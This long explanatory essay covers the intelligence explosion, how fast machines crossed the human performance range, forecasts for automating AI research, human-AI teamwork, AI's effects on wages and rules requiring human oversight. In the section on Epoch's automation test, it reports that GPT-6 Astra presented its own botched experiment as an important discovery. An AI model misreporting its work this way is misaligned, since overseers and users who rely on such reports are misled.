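I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, gave the classic argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as reinvestment. A mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

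In a talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, Nick Bostrom compares AI to a train that "doesn't stop at humanville station". He describes years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, and many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and then a "village idiot". In his account, the machine passes Ed Witten, one of the most admired living physicists, moments later.

This picture assumes that all humans are close together in intelligence. The brains of a dull person and a genius have almost the same design, and both differ far more from a mouse's brain. If the gap between the two people is tiny compared with the distance AI has already covered, AI should cross it very quickly. Kurzweil adds that machines can copy skills to one another, so a machine that equals people will "necessarily soar past" them.

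A narrow human range would make the passage short even if Good's feedback were slow, and the feedback could carry a machine across even a wide range. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, explains that the width matters in practice because it affects how long people would have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten their existence.

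### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts looked at how long machines had actually taken to cross the human range at particular tasks.

| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Higher rating than any person, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Best in the world, 2017 | More than 30 years |
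| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | Strong professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained adult, 2012 | Practised annotator, 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the best records. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player has 1500, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person had achieved. A 1957 program played at about 800, though the source for that number is poor, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. AI Impacts does not count Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the crossing, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. So even in chess, the date when a machine became better than the best human could be 1997 or 2006, depending on whether one match is enough.

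Machines gained about 43 points a year over those 49 years. At a steady pace, they would have needed 16 years to get from a beginner's level to an average player's and another 32 to reach Carlsen's. Anyone asking in 1960 when machines would beat humans at chess would have needed to specify which humans. As Bostrom predicted, machines kept improving past the human level, but their progress didn't speed up much. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006.

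*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the end of the crossing in 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and by October a newer version was winning 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him.

Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained acquaintances, who labelled between 74% and 89% of the images correctly, with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet scored 84.7% in 2012, above the median but below the best of the five, and in 2015 programs passed Karpathy's 94.9%. Five people are a small sample, and the human range might look wider, and the crossing slower, if people devoted careers to labelling photographs as some do to chess.

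These histories count against the idea that the human range is narrow, but they don't explain why people with such similar brains differ so much. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests harmful mutations as an explanation. Every generation inherits some new ones, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one, yet nobody would infer that getting from one to the other is a small step for engineers. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference from similar brains to a quick passage through the human range, saying "This whole line of reasoning is wrong." Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein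 Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found the histories "very convincing" and tried to reconcile them with the intuition that Einstein and the village idiot are close together.

AI Impacts cautions that most of its examples are board games, that general intelligence may behave differently, and that machines that improve themselves could cross the range of human ability much faster than machines that people improve.

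More recent crossings have been quicker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) examined tests on which language models overtook experts. When GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, appeared in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, after experts had translated the problems for them, and 35 in 2025, when the system read the problems itself. Margondai and colleagues estimate that models usually go from well below expert level to expert level or better in one to two years.

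Part of the difference in speed arises because the language models were first measured at a higher level, since a model that gets 39% on graduate physics questions is no beginner. But chess programs needed decades of work on chess to go from beginner to champion, while the same few language models have crossed the range in many subjects at once. This makes a quick passage more plausible than it looked in 2020, at least for subjects that people learn from text and that are easy to mark, though the dates for different subjects still needn't coincide.

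### No common scale

Machines could surpass humans at a single moment only if intelligence lay along a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists. Building one would require listing every kind of mental task, weighting each one, measuring performance on all of them and combining the results. A different but equally reasonable set of weights could give a very different result.

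Suppose a machine scores 95 at mathematics and 20 at housework, while a person scores 40 and 90. The person leads by 65 to 57.5 if the two skills count equally, but the machine leads by 80 to 50 if mathematics counts for four-fifths of the total. Testing them further would not show which weighting is right.

Once the machine is ahead on every item, it wins however the items are weighted. Machines can therefore surpass people even without a common scale, but the crossing is then a period instead of a moment. The period begins when a machine first does better than people at something on the list, and it ends when machines do better at everything on it. It began long ago with calculators and is still under way.

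By the time machines surpass humans at the last skills, they will be far ahead in the ones they mastered early. Chess is already an example. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. Carlsen's peak rating was 676 points below that of the top program of 2020, so he could have expected to score about 2% against it. This figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

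Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant result in one area doesn't show that it has broad abilities. Walsh says an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, that wouldn't settle how intelligent Astra is, even if it's true.

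Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and call the generality of human intelligence an illusion. They say that people are specialists in the tasks their ancestors needed for survival, and seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is brilliant at chess compared with other people but plays far worse than programs that are fairly easy to write. In their view, he is good at chess only by human standards.

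Musk and Hassabis objected that a brain can in principle learn anything that a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic limits people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is equally true of any machine. If nothing that exists is general, we can no longer use the word "general" to describe the large difference between a person and a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who share much of this scepticism, accept that people are broader than chess programs by almost any plausible measure.

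Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AI should specialise, because a system that spreads finite resources over everything will lose to one that concentrates them. This argument would be decisive if skills were independent, but learning one often helps with another. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, because a system must learn so much about the world to predict the next word well that it gains many other abilities. The broad progress of language models supports him. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger point when they argue that a machine could be extremely powerful while lacking many human skills, so people who wait for one that has them all may be watching for the wrong event.

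The scores that the AGI Society collected for GPT-6 Astra are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. These percentages don't show where Astra is ahead of people, because a typical adult would score close to zero on FrontierMath and might do well on OSWorld. Astra's abilities relative to that adult's are even more uneven than its scores. Machines are further behind at physical work. According to Margondai and colleagues, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

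Goertzel's remark that the human level is "an arbitrary point" fits both sides of this argument. If the level is arbitrary, there is no reason for machines to stop there, as Bostrom says. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote Goertzel on the difficulty of ranking all possible systems in a simple hierarchy with people at one level.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a region with vague borders is still a real destination. He was replying to people who say that the growing disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves the concept empty. The Alps, for example, have no exact edge. People driving towards them agree at first that they haven't arrived, start to argue in the foothills, and agree again among the peaks. We should expect more disagreement as machines enter a region like that. Disagreement can't prove that they have entered it, since people also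 argue about empty concepts. But the argument from weights gives a reason to think the region is real, because people would have nothing to argue about if a machine were ahead on every item.

### What a singularity requires

An intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. It requires research that speeds up as its own results improve. Economists have long used a simple equation to describe technological progress, and it shows which comparison matters. Let *A* be the level of a technology and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

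rate of change of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers makes progress 68% faster, and it falls short of 100% because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

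Suppose that λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, and that people do all the research. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to *L*^0.75 / *A*^0.5, so it falls as the technology improves unless the workforce keeps growing. If the workforce grows at a rate *n*, the technology's growth rate settles at λ*n* / (1 − φ). With continuous compounding, a workforce growing at a rate of one third a year would produce technological growth of 50% a year, but the workforce would have to become 28 times as large in a decade, and the human population can't grow that fast for long.

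Now suppose that the technology is AI and that machines take over all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ + φ),

where *k* is another constant. Everything now depends on whether the exponents add up to more than 1. In this table, *A* is growing at a rate of 50% a year when the machines take over.

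| λ + φ | Improvement after 4 years | Improvement after 7 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 times | 12 times | Percentage growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 7 times | 33 times | Growth stays at 50% a year |
| 1.25 | 16 times | 4,096 times | Infinite after 8 years |

In the last row, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before. The first takes about 15 months, and the infinitely many that follow take less than seven more years in total. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, when chips, electricity or time for experiments runs short. It also assumes that machines do all the research, and any work that still needs people could delay the rest. But replacing human researchers with machines turns steady growth into an explosion, even with the same two exponents. The exponents are hard to measure because AI companies have been adding staff,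 chips and experience at the same time.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ranked. The equation doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, because *A* can be something much narrower, such as how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed result.

The human standard in this model is the whole research workforce. A machine that matched a typical adult at everything would add almost nothing to AI research. Good's definition is too demanding in one way, because a machine could add a great deal while being good only at the activities that improve machines. It is not demanding enough in another, because even a machine that matches the best researcher adds little if only a few copies can run. Suppose a company employs 2,000 researchers and a new machine equals the best of them, but needs so many chips that the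 company can run only 20 copies. The company has gained about 1% more labour. At 50% a year, the software would take nine years to become 100 times as efficient, which would let the same chips run 2,000 copies.

The gap between AI matching one researcher and matching all of them would disappear if running thousands of copies were affordable from the start. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the number of copies may already be a smaller obstacle than the quality of each copy's research.

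Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a less specific version of the same idea, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to one of its chapters, describes the levels he distinguishes. A machine first reaches the human baseline, then the "crossover", where it starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It later equals the whole of human civilisation, and finally far exceeds it. Bostrom thought that moving from human level to superintelligence would probably take minutes to years rather than decades.

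The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the staff would save 0.05% of that time. Google's next improvement would come very slightly sooner, and the feedback would take a long time to matter.

The guide's writer wasn't convinced by Bostrom's argument for a fast transition. A promising project may attract more money and staff, but this often happens without the project outgrowing the rest of the world's contribution to it. Bostrom also suggested that a machine of human level could improve rapidly by reading the whole internet. The writer answered that it would probably have read it already on the way to that level, which is what happened with language models. The objection about the outside world's contribution is weaker now, because AI companies use their own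 models heavily in their research.

### Milestones for automated research

Forecasters who study the intelligence explosion now try to predict when AI research will be automated, rather than when AGI will arrive. One milestone is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, an AI worth more to a company than its human programmers. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is close to what the equation requires because it is defined by comparison with a team of the world's best researchers.

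The group first used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe the choices behind such a forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his estimate that the horizon doubles every four months, lowering the requirement alone brought his date forward by about six months.

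METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's model for depending too much on one uncertain number, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that number could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, Lifland and colleagues had described the same weakness themselves and added that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

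They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. For example, if programmers today were 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the remainder would be 0.5. If that doubled every six months, it would reach 4 after 18 months, and programmers would be five times as fast as without AI.

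| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

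The November forecast came from METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion.

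With a λ of 0.75, a company would have to double its research labour to become 1.7 times as fast. By this rough measure, AI already contributes about as much to Anthropic's progress as its human researchers do, which would put the company near Bostrom's crossover. But the value of λ is invented, the 80% is a guess, and much of the gain comes from AI that helps researchers rather than replacing them. A constant 1.7-fold speed-up would not produce an explosion, so the important evidence will be whether the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve.

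Programming may also be easier to automate than deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste. METR's simpler model doesn't separate the two, so METR uses it to date the milestones but not to predict how fast AI would improve afterwards. The gap may be closing, since Opus 5.5 got a borderline result on METR's task of designing a useful test.

Whether machines outperform humans also depends on how much time both have. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Today's models can work productively for much longer, but research programmes last for years.

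### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's two well-known dates, 2029 and 2045, refer to different events, though people sometimes treat them as rival predictions of the same one. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he stands by his 1999 prediction that computers will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, which compares them with one person. His date for the singularity is 2045, and he predicted that the machines built that year would have a billion times the intelligence of all the people alive when he was writing.

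The machine being compared changes too, from a single computer in 2029 to a whole year's production in 2045. He chose 2029 because he thought the software would be ready by then. In an article for Scientific American, he expected a $1,000 computer to equal a brain in raw power earlier, by about 2020, and the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029.

Kurzweil (2001) made the same distinction between one person and everyone when he wrote only about computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy the power of one human brain by about 2023 and of all human brains by about 2049. He counted ten billion brains, so the two dates are 33 doublings of computing power apart. Matching the brains of a research workforce of 100,000 people would take nearly 17 doublings, about half the total, so on that schedule $1,000 would buy that much raw power in the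 second half of the 2030s.

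## Whether people are still needed once machines are ahead

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who believed them. In 1998 Joy met Kurzweil by chance after a conference and left with part of Kurzweil's next book. One passage troubled Joy so much that he wrote a long essay for *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

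The passage describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people and no human work is necessary. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until nobody could run society without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". No machine has to seize power for this to happen. In the other, a small elite controls the large systems and everyone else is "superfluous". Kurzweil reveals only on the next page of his book that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

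In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s futurists expected a small nuclear generator in every house and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. That is a good reason to distrust dramatic forecasts. But Kaczynski's argument begins with the assumption that machines are already better at everything, so slow progress would postpone the problem without refuting the argument.

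One weakness in the argument is that "necessary" can mean several things. People may be needed because they improve the result, because someone will pay them enough to live on, or because the law or other people insist on a human being. These reasons don't always apply together. A volunteer firefighter improves the result but earns nothing. Where the law requires a notary to witness a contract, the notary may add little to it.

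### How long people stayed useful in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any amount of computer help. According to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the largest were eight events held from 2005 to 2008, and players called a team of humans and computers a "centaur".

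Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the 2005 event against teams that included grandmasters. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human partner's main contribution was usually deciding which program to trust when several disagreed, not understanding chess. Chess programs then became so strong that this no longer helped. The choice mattered again when new programs appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by then another program was making it.

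It is hard to say when people stopped being useful. *AI in Chess* puts the end of the centaur era at about 2014, but in a large online tournament that year, centaurs still won more games than programs playing alone. Marginal Revolution, writing in February 2024, says only that the programs had been too strong "for years". If 2014 is roughly right, people kept improving the result for eight years after a program's rating passed every human's, and for 17 years after Deep Blue's victory.

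### Knowing when to trust the machine

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on teams outside chess, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*.

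The human-machine teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23 (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person to a better AI lowered its performance by 0.54. Teams also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

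Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the difference with one group's experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks. The last column of this table is calculated rather than measured, and shows how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were independent.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
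| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Both teams could have beaten the better partner by a wide margin if the person had always known which answer to believe. Under the same assumption, people chose the right side in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI over hotel reviews. They would have done better by always deferring to the AI, which was right in 69% of those disagreements. In disagreements over the birds, people chose the right side 86% of the time. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer.

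Stronger machines have not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Across the 420 papers, teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

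Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most of the models in it are probably weaker than today's.

Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, but doctors gained little from having access to it. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it.

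Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of the experiments for some of these disappointing results. In the typical study from Vaccaro's first collection, people worked through 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people got this feedback. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, teams with feedback did 0.3 standard deviations better than the better partner alone, while teams without it did 0.31 worse. The 0.3 figure is uncertain, and no study tested feedback by giving it to some people and not others.

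Someone who works with the same system for years gets much more feedback than these volunteers did, so the experiments probably underestimate how well experienced teams perform. However, feedback can also teach people to defer to the AI. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had enough information to recognise that it was better. Following the AI can bring a team up to its level, but if the person always follows it, the team doesn't need them.

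### Trying to automate a research group

In these experiments, researchers had already defined the task and how to mark the answers, but many jobs include deciding what the task is. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in the October round.

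In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that staff judged each piece of work by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. None of the six models that Hong tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard expected of an employee either.

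A machine that scores 65% may have met the easiest criteria and done less than 65% of the job. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. Someone who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report, and finding the mistake takes much of the skill needed to run the experiment.

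Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove the tasks that models have mastered, the models will always seem to fail at the whole job. Including the chart task would have made the result roughly one success in twelve, which is still far from replacing the staff but shows how their work is changing.

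In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. His verdict is compatible with Epoch's, because a machine can be better than most experts at most of the separate tasks while people are still needed to do the rest.

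### Why a slower worker can still be useful

Even if machines became better at every part of every job, people could still have useful work to do. The reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 when writing about trade between countries. Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

| Output in one hour | Reports | Letters | Letters given up for each report |
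|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a machine writes reports ten times as fast as a person and letters twice as fast. Their office needs 80 letters and as many reports as possible in an eight-hour day. Working alone, the machine spends four hours on the letters and writes 40 reports in the other four. If the person writes all the letters, the machine can write 80 reports. The person's help doubles the number of reports, even though the person is slower at both tasks.

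The example depends on the office having only one machine. Each hour of the person's work saves half an hour of machine time. If the office can rent another machine for $60 an hour, it won't pay the person more than $30 an hour. If the rent falls to $6, the most it will pay is $3. The person can still do useful work because of comparative advantage, but the wage may be too low to live on.

Epoch AI estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year, and that the computing power under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If the price of the machine in the example fell that fast, the highest possible wage would drop from $30 to about $2.30 in a year.

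Horses are an uncomfortable precedent for people. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about three million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but for most of them it was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People, unlike horses, can own property, vote and learn new trades, but only learning new trades helps them earn a wage.

Low wages would matter less if machines made everything else cheap too, but food and housing require land and energy, which machines may also need. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought competing robot industries would drive the price of "matter, energy, and space" beyond what humans could afford.

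Suppose someone earns $100 a day and needs $10 for land and energy and $10 for other necessities. If machines reduce both the wage and the cost of the other necessities to a tenth, while land and energy cost the same as before, the person earns $10 but needs $11. If land and energy become more expensive, as Moravec expected, the shortfall is larger.

### Bottlenecks

Wages behave very differently if, unlike in the example so far, the machine can't do the person's work. A law firm might use machines to draft contracts but need people to negotiate them, so faster drafting helps only if there are enough negotiators. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable.

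A simple equation shows what can happen. Let *H* be the amount of human work and *M* the amount of machine work, with

output = 2*HM* / (*H* + *M*).

If either amount is zero, the firm produces nothing. The wage in the table is the extra output per unit of work from a small increase in human work. *H* is always 1.

| Machine work | Output | Wage | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
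| 9 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 90% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 99, and machines can also do the human part | 50.00 | 0.50 | 1% |

In the first three rows, the number of machines grows 99-fold but output less than doubles, because the human work limits it. People capture nearly all the benefit, and their wage almost quadruples. In the last row, machines learn to do the human part equally well. The firm can then divide 100 units of work evenly between the two parts, so output rises to 50, while the wage falls back to where it began.

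A bottleneck can make people richer for years and then disappear quickly. Rising wages in the meantime wouldn't show that people's jobs were safe, because the more expensive human work becomes, the more a company gains by automating it.

Anthropic may be an early example. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports the company's finding that by August 2026 its agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. In interactive sessions, the agents spent 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer, so with instant replies those sessions would take a fifth as long. That makes a quick, reliable employee very valuable, but it also gives Anthropic a strong reason to build agents that ask fewer questions.

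### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, brought these ideas together in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that machines could do all economically valuable work if they had enough computing power. He divides work into what he calls bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to.

As computing power becomes more plentiful, the economy in his model eventually automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in step with computing power. Each person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and workers' share of all income approaches zero.

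If replacing an accountant takes 20 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the accountant's wage approaches $40 an hour. If better software can do the work with two chips, the wage approaches $4. But if new uses for AI push the rent up to $20 an hour per chip, the wage returns to $40. So the wage depends on the number of chips needed and the rent per chip, which could move in opposite directions, rather than on the accountant's skill compared with other people's.

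This could change which jobs pay well. Employers now pay a lot for abilities that few people have, such as advanced mathematics, but in the economy Restrepo describes they would pay for abilities that take a lot of computing power to imitate. A mathematician whose work a few chips could do might earn less than a plumber, if robots that can repair old pipes remain expensive to run.

Restrepo's result about workers' share of income doesn't mean that wages must fall. In the last row of the table above, people receive only 1% of the income but earn the same as they did at the start. A 3% tax on the machines' income, paid out to people, would more than make up for the fall from 1.96 to 0.50. Moravec also thought that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. Whether they would is a political question. Kaczynski's argument is most troubling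 here, because workers have often won concessions by threatening to stop work, and that threat is useless when owners don't depend on workers.

The model describes a distant endpoint, and present evidence on jobs is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite Danish payroll records on 25,000 workers, which showed that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption. More recently, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that one in five American workers gives AI work that used to go to a colleague or contractor. Dominguez reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic. GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* says that a typical person's chance of finding well-paid work could begin to decline beyond some level of automation, but that researchers disagree on what to expect.

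### Work that people want people to do

Some customers will pay for a human even when a machine is better. A phone can beat the world chess champion, but *AI in Chess* puts the number of Chess.com users at 250 million, and spectators still follow tournaments between people. They want to see what a person can do under pressure, and a stronger machine can't show them that.

However, very few chess players make a living from the game, and audiences mostly follow a small number of stars. Teachers, nurses and waiters have a better chance of making a living, because each can serve only a limited number of people. Their customers would still need money. If most people earned their living by serving one another, they would have to sell something to the owners of machines to pay for energy and food.

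### Rules that require a person

The law can reserve a decision for people whether or not they make it well. Utah is gradually relaxing such a rule. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there in October without the patient seeing a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

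Each stage in Utah takes less of a doctor's time per patient than the one before, so the law still requires a doctor but creates work for very few. The requirement is also meant to be temporary and can be lifted if the machine performs well.

Other rules treat human involvement as permanent. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies require. The policies may even make a bad system look safe. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%.

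Oversight also becomes harder to justify as machines improve. A reviewer who catches half of a machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions would reduce a 20% error rate to 11.6%, but would raise a 2% error rate to almost 3%. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors to find out what share reviewers catch, which would at least show whether a particular reviewer helps.

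Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The evidence is weak because the study followed only 19 doctors and the patients before and after were different. But if the effect is real, a rule that relies on doctors to step in when the machine fails should also require them to practise without it.

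Some people would require a human decision even if a machine's would be more accurate. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He is concerned with who answers for a decision, so a machine's better record would not by itself satisfy him.

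One objection to keeping people responsible for decisions is that someone can lose their life or freedom because of a less accurate decision, and the victim may not be comforted to know that a person was responsible. This objection is strongest when a person must approve each case. People can also remain responsible by deciding what a system is for, setting its limits, and shutting it down if it does harm, which wouldn't require a doctor to second-guess every diagnosis. The gradual dependence that Kaczynski described could still undermine this arrangement, because people who formally control a system may stop understanding it well enough to reject its recommendations.

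### Ahead of which people

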